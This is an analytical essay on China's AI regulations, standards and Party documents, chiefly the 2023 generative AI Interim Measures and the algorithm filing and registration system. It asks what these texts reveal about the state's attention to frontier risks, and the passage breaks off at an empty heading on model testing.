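# What China's AI Regulations, Standards and Party Documents Show About Its Safety Priorities

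## What kinds of official document China issues on AI, and what each can show

China has no single AI law. It governs AI through Communist Party decisions, general laws on data and networks, ministry rules, technical standards and voluntary guidance, which differ greatly in legal force. The first major binding rule on algorithms came out at the end of 2021 and covered the recommendation systems that pick what people see online. A rule on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in November 2022, and one on generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) in 2023. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, found that information control was a central goal of all three, though the generative AI rule was still a draft when the paper was written.

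Outsiders rely on these texts because they can see little else. They have no access to a police bureau's software or a military laboratory's experiments. Sheehan says this leads to two bad habits among foreign commentators: some dismiss the regulations as meaningless because the Party leadership can ignore its own rules, while others cite them as proof that a rival is pulling ahead. Neither group spends much time on what the texts require.

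Two questions about each document matter for judging how seriously the Chinese state takes AI safety. The first is whether its treatment of security and control covers frontier risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from the most capable models. The second is whether it binds the state's own users of AI, meaning the government agencies, police and intelligence bodies, military units and state laboratories that build or run AI for their own purposes.

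The two kinds of frontier risk are misuse, where people use a model to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and loss of control (失控), where an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or correct. Chinese texts use "loss of control" more loosely than this, so readers need the whole sentence to tell which risk is meant. For example, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The passage is concerned with terrorists obtaining that knowledge, which is misuse.

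### Who issues what, and what a breach costs

| Document | Issuer | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee of the Communist Party | Party members, including most senior officials | Party discipline; no fine for a company |
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope | Any penalty, up to detention |
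| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Everyone within its scope | Fines, closure, loss of licence; no new power to detain |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | A ministry or similar regulator | Those its text covers, mostly companies | Penalties set in higher laws; on its own, only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Makers and providers of the product or service | A ban on sale or supply; civil, administrative or criminal liability |
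| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a company's own declaration adopts it | Nothing by itself |
| Guidance, opinions, committee documents | Ministries, expert and technical committees | Nobody outside government directly | Nothing by itself |
| Article in a Party journal or newspaper | A named or pen-named author | Nobody | Nothing |
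| Military regulation | Central Military Commission | The armed forces | The military's own procedures |

Party decisions sit outside the legal hierarchy but guide the rules made within it. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the statute on who may make which rules, places all lawmaking under Party leadership. A company cannot violate a Party decision in the legal sense, but officials treat one as an instruction to produce something. According to Sheehan, a Central Committee outline of December 2020 was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The outline contained no penalties, but China had binding rules on both within two years.

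Some Party texts carry more authority than others. Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, calls the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most important of them. Central Committee decisions, such as that of its Third Plenum in July 2024, also carry the leadership's collective authority. The Politburo's "collective study sessions", where an expert lectures the top leaders on a chosen topic, are a weaker signal. CSIS, a US think tank that translates Chinese documents, treats them as a sign of what the leaders find important, but a session on a topic doesn't show that they have made a decision about it.

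On the state side the order is strict: laws outrank State Council regulations, which outrank ministry rules. A ministry rule may not add to the duties of citizens or companies unless a higher text gives it grounds to. The power to punish shrinks on the way down as well. Under the National People’s Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only a law can create detention, and a ministry rule mostly fills in the detail of penalties that already exist higher up. Where no higher text covers the matter, the ministry can create a warning, a notice of criticism or a fine under a ceiling that the State Council sets. Documents below that level cannot create penalties at all. So with any "interim measures" it is worth checking which laws they cite, because most of the force comes from there. ("Interim" means provisional. It does not mean optional.)

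The same statute bars officials from punishing anyone under an unpublished provision, so any rule that can lawfully cost a company money should be on the public record. That record may not show how officials apply the rule. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts.

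The CAC is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Unusually, it is a Party body that operates under a state agency's name. It grew out of the Party's propaganda system and houses the secretariat of a top-level cybersecurity commission chaired by Xi Jinping, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers explains to Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*. This closeness to Xi gives a CAC rule more political weight than the rule's place in the table suggests. Given the agency's propaganda background, content control is an expected topic in its documents, while a passage on biological weapons is further from its usual work.

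In 2022, DigiChina doubted whether CAC rules legally counted as departmental rules, since the CAC was not formally part of the State Council. A 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law probably eased the problem by letting bodies "prescribed by law" issue binding rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration rather than the CAC, but both are Party entities with a nominal state identity.

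Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, a committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. It dates from April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry in the database of UNIDIR, a UN research institute. A CAC deputy director, for example, was scheduled to speak at the opening session of the committee's "standards week" in March 2026, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

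Non-binding standards become binding more easily than other non-binding texts. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) prohibits making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. National security is one of the permitted grounds for writing such standards. AI has at least one mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, which has been in force since September 2025 according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a page by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

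Most AI standards are recommended, and some begin as technical documents, which rank lower. In March 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on the security of generative AI services, and that May it released a draft GB/T standard based on it. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, calls such documents "quasi-standards" that fill the gap until a national standard exists.

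A recommended standard can become binding, or close to it, in several ways. Lawmakers can write it into a law or regulation, as *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), from Finland's foreign policy institute FIIA, points out. A company that announces it follows a standard becomes liable in civil law if its products fall short. SESEC also sees an established pattern of voluntary standards becoming, in practice, a condition of market access. Companies can therefore face more pressure to comply than a GB/T label suggests. Outsiders also cannot always read these standards. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that China finalised a standard on data annotation in April 2025, but that CSET had not found a public full text when it published the snapshot.

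The last kind of document is the article in a Party outlet such as *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, or the *People's Daily*, its newspaper. These articles are not binding. One signed by a senior leader is worth reading as policy, but one signed by a scholar shows only that the editors were willing to print that view. Articles under a pen name are often written jointly by an editorial team or a department, so they may carry more weight than one person's opinion, though outsiders can seldom tell who approved them. Research by RAND, a US research organisation, on *tifa*, the Party's fixed political formulas, suggests that a formula gets its authority from the leaders or institutions behind it and from its placement in Party documents, not from how often it is repeated. A new phrase in a journal is therefore worth noting, but it is much more significant once it appears in a Central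 Committee text.

### *Anquan* and "controllable"

Two words cause more misreading than all the legal machinery. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese does not force a writer to choose. "Controllable" (可控) is nearly as slippery. Senior leaders have for years called on officials to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Here is that line in two English versions, both defensible:

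- Ensure that AI is safe and reliable and stays under human control.
- Ensure that AI is secure and reliable and stays under China's own control.

An AI safety researcher could have written the first, while the second belongs in a national security strategy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) judged from context that leaders had meant something close to the second, with an emphasis on national security and sovereign control.

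"Controllable" has at least three uses: technology that people can direct and stop, content that the Party can police, and a supply chain that no foreign government can cut. *Anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security," is just as broad. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms requires companies to complete an *anquan* self-assessment, which sounds like a safety test in English. Sheehan thinks its purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. The meaning has to be inferred from the surrounding text, and where that leaves it unclear, he writes "safety/security."

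Some wording is less ambiguous. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms that called for ensuring AI is always under human control. The norms were soft law and ranked near the bottom of the hierarchy of official documents. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words at a much higher level, though in a text about international governance. Even this wording may reflect concern about Party control as well as human control. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's.

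### How much a document can prove

A text is evidence of a priority only to the extent that a state with other priorities would have written something different. That depends on how specific the text is, whether it binds anyone, what its issuer gives up by issuing it, and whether it is meant for domestic officials or foreigners.

An official document can be specific without being binding. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding, but its 2025 version advises keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets. That advice is far more specific than any call for "controllable" AI.

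What regulators would give up to keep a requirement is harder to see, and it often becomes clear only when companies object. TC260's March 2024 document required providers building on another firm's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to use one registered with the authorities. Industry and many experts objected, and the draft national standard two months later left the requirement out. Regulators evidently did not value that control enough to accept slower development. A requirement that regulators keep despite similar objections is stronger evidence of their priorities than one that nobody has yet opposed.

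Readers can also check who a document is meant for. The 2025 Framework came with an official English translation and a reference to China's global initiative, which suggest a diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that it mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. China released it at a domestic cybersecurity week and brought a different, vaguer initiative to the UN the week after, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risk from Britain's 2023 summit, is weaker evidence of its domestic priorities. The declaration placed no new requirements on signatories, and Sheehan notes that Beijing had another good reason to sign, which was to keep its place in international discussions.

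Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Write H for the hypothesis that the state gives frontier risk high priority and E for the appearance of a document. In odds form the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds that H is true after reading the document. The first bracket on the right is the odds before reading it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the document if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

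A ministry's general statement that AI must be safe and controllable is very weak evidence that the state is worried about frontier risk. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a reader might start with a 25% probability that it is worried. A worried state would very probably issue such a statement (say 0.95), but so would a state that cared only about censorship and diplomacy (0.90). The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.35 and the probability from 25% to 26%.

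Suppose instead that the state issues a binding rule barring developers from releasing a model until they have tested whether it helps with biological weapons. Even a worried state might not have got that far, so I assume a 0.30 chance of such a rule if the state is worried and 0.03 if it isn't. The rule is then ten times as likely under a worried state, and seeing it raises the estimated probability that the state is worried from 25% to 77%. If no such rule appears, the ratio is 0.70 to 0.97, and the estimate falls only to 19%.

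Many weak statements are no substitute for one strong one. Ten general statements, treated as independent evidence, would raise a reader's estimate from 25% to 36%. But the Party's media repeat fixed formulas word for word, so once the first statement has appeared, the other nine are expected and their likelihood ratios are very close to 1. When analysts disagree, it is usually about the ratio's denominator, which is how likely an indifferent state was to write the same thing.

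Silence about the military is the hardest to interpret. The Central Military Commission makes the armed forces' regulations, its legal bureau reviews military rules, and military standards have a separate system, according to NPC Observer. A civilian AI rule would probably leave out the military whether or not it had strict internal controls, so the omission is very weak evidence about those controls. The police and civilian agencies, however, answer to the State Council, whose regulations can cover them, and the Ministry of Public Security co-issued the 2021 and 2022 rules on algorithms and deepfakes. An exemption for these bodies in a civilian text is therefore a deliberate choice.

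## The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI

China's main binding rule on chatbots and image generators is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. In July it issued a softer final text with six other ministries and agencies. Both versions are public, so readers can compare them to see what the regulators dropped and what they kept. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023) prints the two Chinese texts side by side. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives the draft in English. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of a database of AI laws, is an unofficial English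 translation of the final text.

### Who has to comply

In DigiChina's translation, Article 2 of the draft covered the research, development and use of generative AI products "and" the provision of services to the public, so it seemed to apply to laboratories as well as to companies with customers. Helen Toner of CSET found this odd in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), because all the other articles applied to providers of products and services.

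Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, think the translation is misleading. They read the draft as applying to those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public, so it never covered developers who did not serve the public. The Chinese sentence supports this reading because it has no "and" at that point and describes everyone the rule binds in one clause. 川島 (2025), in the Japanese discussion paper *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, instead treats the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service.

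The final text clarified the scope by dropping the word for "research and develop" (研发) from the sentence that sets it and adding a paragraph that excludes industry associations, companies, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies and "related professional bodies, etc." when they research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A government office's in-house system is not a public-facing service either. The words "to the public" were already in the April draft, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes them as an important addition.

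The exclusion has limits. Articles 7 and 8 regulate training data and data labelling, so once a developer offers a model to the public, its duties also cover how it built the model. A company that sells access through a programming interface, which lets other firms build on its model, still counts as a provider. Foreign services count too if the mainland public can use them. Under Article 20, the CAC notifies other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, takes these measures to include blocking the services.

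Neither version defines "the public". In the DigiChina forum, lawyers from Covington & Burling asked whether it meant only consumers or also business customers. The exclusion exempts a company that uses a tool in-house, but it is less clear whether it also exempts the company that sold it the tool.

Models used only inside the company that built them are the important case for frontier risk. A Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it internally, to write code or do research, and the Measures impose no duties until it offers the model to the public. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it counts a company's own use of a finished AI system as putting it into service.

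### What changed between April and July

| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Twelve kinds | Thirteen kinds |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to improve all four |
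| Users' identity | Real-name check | No such clause |
| Users' data | No profiling; no passing on of what users type in | No unnecessary collection; no *unlawful* passing on |
| Overreliance and addiction | Duty to protect all users | Duty to protect minors |
| Non-compliant output | Filter it and retrain within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
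| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service; writing malware is a named example | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service; keep records and report; no examples |
| Security assessment | Every public-facing service, before launch | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine created by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Most of the requirements in the table became easier for companies to meet, with the main exception being the rules on banned content in Article 4. Both the draft and the final text invoke the "core socialist values", a Party list of twelve virtues, and ban content that promotes separatism, terrorism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The final text added content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image, and put "social stability" next to national unity. It also dropped a catch-all ban on anything that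 might disturb the economic or social order, and tied the list to content that laws and regulations already prohibit. This gives providers a stronger case in a dispute. Article 4 now binds users as well as providers.

The discrimination clause lists eight grounds in both the draft and the final measures, but the final Chinese text drops race (种族) and adds health. AGORA's English version still has "race", so English readers can easily miss the change. The final text also omits the draft's separate ban on output that discriminates by a user's race, nationality or sex.

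The CAC relaxed the draft's accuracy requirement in response to a technical objection. As Kimball Chen argued in the DigiChina forum, language models learn patterns in text and have no separate test for truth, so no developer could promise that every output would be true. The training-data clause had the same problem. Toner expected that Chinese groups would struggle to assemble the enormous datasets they needed if they had to vouch for the data's truth and diversity. The final wording replaced the draft's demand for a guaranteed result with a requirement to make an effort. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, cites this clause as evidence that Chinese companies can and do push back against regulators.

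Some data duties got lighter, but others expanded. Article 7 now requires lawful sources for foundation models as well as for data, and Article 8 adds requirements to assess the quality of labelled data and to train labellers to raise their awareness of the law.

Under the final Measures, providers must also report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, which the draft had not required. *新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善* (李, 姚 and 欧, 2023), a Chinese newspaper discussion, includes the view that this article (Article 14) works like a safe harbour, because a provider that stops the content, removes it, corrects the model and reports it has stayed within the law. If so, the article gave companies some legal protection as well as giving the state information.

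Article 17 matters most in practice because it leads to the algorithm filing and registration described in the next section. The draft required every generative AI service to undergo a security assessment (安全评估) before it reached the public. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting this requirement to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", a category from earlier internet rules. The final text adopts this limit. It also omits the draft's word "before", although regulators still review such services before launch.

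Article 17 requires an assessment based on a service's influence over an audience, regardless of how much computing power went into the model or what the model can do. A weak chatbot with a large following therefore needs an assessment, while a powerful specialist model for biologists might not, even if anyone could use it.

The penalties shrank least in practice. The CAC dropped a fine, but it was capped at 100,000 yuan, about US$14,000 at the time. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, which contain the heavy penalties. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A ministry rule can't normally create a suspension penalty by itself, so a regulator would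 probably have a stronger legal basis if it cited one of the higher laws. Police penalties and criminal prosecution are also possible.

### Which harms the Measures name

A count of named harms depends on how finely one splits the lists. Splitting the lists in Article 4 at the Chinese commas and enumeration marks, and adding the duty to protect minors in Article 10, gives 31:

| Type of harm | Number named | Examples |
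|---|---|---|
| Banned content | 13 | Subversion, separatism, extremism, obscenity, "false and harmful" information |
| Discrimination | 8 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Harm to individuals | 5 | Damage to health, reputation or privacy |
| Commercial wrongs | 4 | Copyright and patent infringement, unfair competition |
| Overreliance or addiction among minors | 1 | |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0 | |
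| Help with cyberattacks | 0 | |
| AI acting outside human control | 0 | |
| Dangers from a model used only inside its developer | 0 | |

Although the counts for weapons and cyberattacks are zero, the Measures' general provisions can cover some misuse of this kind. Article 4 bans content that endangers national security, and Article 14 requires providers to act when they discover users engaged in illegal activity. A provider whose chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent would probably not escape liability because the Measures don't mention nerve agents. But these provisions don't require anyone to check before release whether a model gives real help to a weapon maker, and Article 14 applies only once the provider discovers the illegal activity.

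Cyber misuse is the only kind of frontier risk that the Measures came close to mentioning. The draft listed code among the outputs it covered and malware among the abuses for which a provider had to cut off a user. The final text, issued in July, dropped both. The change probably had little legal effect, because the final definition of generative AI ends in an open "etc." and providers have a general duty to act against illegal use. Still, keeping the malware example would have placed almost no burden on companies, and nobody in the drafting process seems to have insisted on it.

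The Measures omit loss of control more completely. Their duties are written for a service in which a person asks for something, a model produces it and the provider can switch the service off. No clause deals with a model that pursues a task in ways its operator did not intend, or that resists correction. This was less of a practical problem in 2023 than it is now that AI agents are widely used, so the gap reflects the text's date more than the state's present views.

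The Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a city website's copy of officials' press questions and answers on the Measures, lists the harms they had in mind as false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination. The same answer quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to value the development of 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or general-purpose AI) and to guard against risks. The officials thus quoted a warning about very capable AI from China's top leader, but the harms they listed were familiar internet problems.

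### Why the rule leaves out unreleased models

One well-supported explanation for the Article 2 exclusion is that the government wanted to help its AI companies. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the economy was weak, and American export controls on advanced chips looked like a serious threat. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on Chinese AI policy describes unusual resistance to the draft, with scholars holding roundtables and publishing proposed amendments while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The day before comments closed, a commentary in China Daily (2023) warned that the draft's duties, which ran from research and development to content control, were likely to bring heavy costs.

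The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, is the second signatory of the final version. In China's system, the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence. The final text also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal basis, introduced an article encouraging innovative uses (Article 5) and expanded support for basic technology (Article 6). The draft already encouraged the use of 安全可信 software, tools, computing and data resources, and the final text added chips to that list. The English version of the final text translates 安全可信 as "safe and reliable", but Duan and colleagues place these incentives in the context of American restrictions on chips and computing power, so *anquan* (安全) here probably means supply-chain security.

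Duan and colleagues say the exclusion came from the public comments. They think it greatly reduced the burden at the development stage and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own work. The China Project adds that officials expected wide use inside organisations and saw little point in treating in-house tools like public ones.

The other explanation is that the regulators worried mainly about what the public would read. The public cannot use a model kept inside a laboratory to spread rumours or organise protests, so a regulator concerned with public opinion has little reason to regulate it. Sun and Zeng saw manipulation of public opinion and social mobilisation as the CAC's primary concern. They also pointed out that the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes applied whether a service's customers were individuals, businesses or "the public". In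 April 2023, before the comment period began, the CAC had therefore already chosen a narrower scope than in its previous rules.

A concern with content explains the drafting history much better than a wish to help industry does on its own. The revision removed the accuracy guarantee, the three-month deadline and the fine, but it did not loosen the political content rules, and it added one item to the list of banned content. It also kept the security assessment, the strongest control in the rule, for services that could influence public opinion. A concern with content would also explain why the rule was limited to public services from the start.

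But concern about content doesn't explain why the CAC added a paragraph to exclude research and in-house use. If Sun and Zeng are right about the draft's grammar, it already excluded unreleased models, and the new paragraph mainly gave companies certainty, which looks like a response to industry. Officials probably chose the boundary because of their concern about content, and stated it explicitly to help companies.

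Outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion was in the version that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved in May or came from one of the six other bodies that issued the Measures with it. According to the official Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC meeting approved the Measures on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. The joint order is dated 10 July, about seven weeks later.

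Bureaucratic habit may also have played a part. Rogier Creemers said in the DigiChina forum that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014, with the same lists of banned material and the same liability for large providers. Habit explains the final text less well, because the ministries responsible for science and policing also signed it. Either could have raised dangerous research or cyberattacks, but the text shows no sign that they did.

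None of this shows that officials considered frontier risk in unreleased models and decided to accept it. Duan and colleagues, the Carnegie Endowment and The China Project all describe complaints about cost and feasibility, but none mentions anyone who argued for keeping such models in scope because of what they might do. The exclusion barely changes the odds calculated earlier, because a government seriously worried about frontier AI could easily have written it in 2023, as the EU's similar exemption suggests. The lack of any mention of weapons or loss of control is slightly stronger evidence against such worry, since a worried government could have added a sentence on either with almost no burden on industry.

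The Interim Measures have stayed in place for years. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide recent enough to cover rules on companion AI, still lists generative AI services as part of the current framework, though it doesn't rule out a minor amendment. Regulators have also reused the measures' limit to public services. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The scope clause, as quoted in 贾 and 龙 (2026), *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, again covers only services to the mainland public. By then Chinese models were far more competitive than in 2023, so the limit was not just an emergency concession to an industry that had fallen behind. Its reuse is only modest evidence about frontier risk, because a rule about emotional attachment to chatbots has little reason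 to cover a model without users.

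## Algorithm filing and the registration of generative AI services

A public chatbot in China normally goes through two government procedures, which English-language accounts often confuse. Algorithm filing, which began in 2022, is mostly paperwork. Under generative AI registration, which followed the Interim Measures in 2023, officials try out the model before the public can use it. The Chinese terms add to the confusion because the CAC calls both procedures 备案 (putting something on record). The CAC also has a lighter procedure for apps that call a model someone else has already registered. It is called 登记, the ordinary Chinese word for "registration", although it seems to involve the least scrutiny. Below, "registration" always means the procedure in which officials try out the model, and "local listing" means the lighter procedure for apps.

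### Algorithm filing

The duty to file comes from the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, lists the five types of algorithm that the provisions cover: those that generate content, personalise a feed, rank and select items, search and filter, or make dispatch decisions, such as which driver gets a delivery. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Only services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation" have to be filed. Article 24 gives their providers ten working days after launch to file, which suggests that the requirement was not designed to keep dangerous systems away from the public.

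In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings, from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022) remark in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

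Sheehan and Du then looked at the user manual on the registry's website, which has screenshots of some of the forms that companies fill in. Companies have to name every dataset they used for training and where it came from, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload the *anquan* self-assessment, which the public never sees. Sheehan and Du could not tell what it has to cover, but thought it could include misuse of generative models or attacks on the algorithm, as well as control of public expression. The manual gave no sign that the registry gave the state access to companies' code, although some observers had assumed it did. Officials might not have learned much from the code anyway. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

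Algorithm filing is more like an inventory than an inspection. Sheehan and Du expected the CAC to use it to decide what else to require of companies, and the CAC did require more for generative AI.

### One chatbot, two procedures

Baidu's chatbot ERNIE (文心一言) is a good example to follow through the filing and registration process. The fullest outside account of that process is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. It draws on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process.

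Baidu has two algorithm filings for ERNIE, because the 2022 rule on deepfakes extended the filing duty to firms that supply the technology as well as firms that run the service. One filing covers the consumer app and website, and the other covers products for business customers. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm *anquan*, the self-assessment, and the text for publication.

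For many algorithms the process ends there, but a chatbot open to the public also needs registration. Baidu's own file is secret. For a service of ERNIE's kind, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The company tests its own model and writes a security self-assessment. It attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials can question the model before launch.
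3. If officials don't like the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
4. The provincial office sends the case up to the CAC in Beijing, which publishes the service's registration number once it has passed.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The process also kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide to the next one's.

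No official source explains what the government's testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control would be central to the tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report in which people involved described officials putting batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI.

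The public can see ERNIE's short algorithm descriptions and, for any registered service, a name and number. The self-assessment, test questions and scores are secret, as are the names of companies stuck in the process. Some of this secrecy has a legal basis in Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which, in AGORA's translation, requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and inspectors to protect any state or commercial secrets they learn. The CAC could therefore be asking some developers about weapons or cyberattacks without outsiders knowing. The interviews and press reports contain no sign of this, but they are limited evidence and mostly date from 2024.

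Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many firms only have to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Sheehan describes regulators who withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. The Interim Measures do not create a licence, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had come first and formal law might follow. A company also can't formally fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. But a company that can't launch until officials are satisfied effectively needs a licence, so Sheehan's description seems closer to the truth for public chatbots. *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), by a Tongji University law scholar, similarly describes a system of security assessment and filing "before market entry" (上市前).

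### How many services have passed, and what the state punishes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed registration and 955 apps or functions had completed local listing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

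| Running total at the end of | Services registered | Apps and functions on local lists |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC registered about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling with the volume and was considering reserving thorough review for a smaller number of high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The rapid growth of local listing fits that promise. We can't tell from the totals whether each registered model now gets less attention than in 2024.

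Not all of the 1,245 services are powerful models. The latest batch includes three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship. Foreign brands are on the list too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a headline reporting that Apple Intelligence had completed the procedure for tablets and laptops. Many models never appear on the list. In May 2024 the Chinese tech outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, and about 45% of them had registered. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise points out that these institutions may never have meant to put their models online.

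Enforcement has mainly concerned missing approvals and illegal content. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China (quoted in 解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The company was protecting itself, so the removal was not strictly an official penalty.

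The state itself has acted on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against "chaos" in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The two official lists still hold only 2,200 entries between them, so most of the 14,000 products were probably never on them. The totals don't show what each product had done wrong, and the products could include a tool for writing malware. Still, the CAC measures success in pieces of information removed, which suggests that it is mostly policing content.

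### The rules for testing a model

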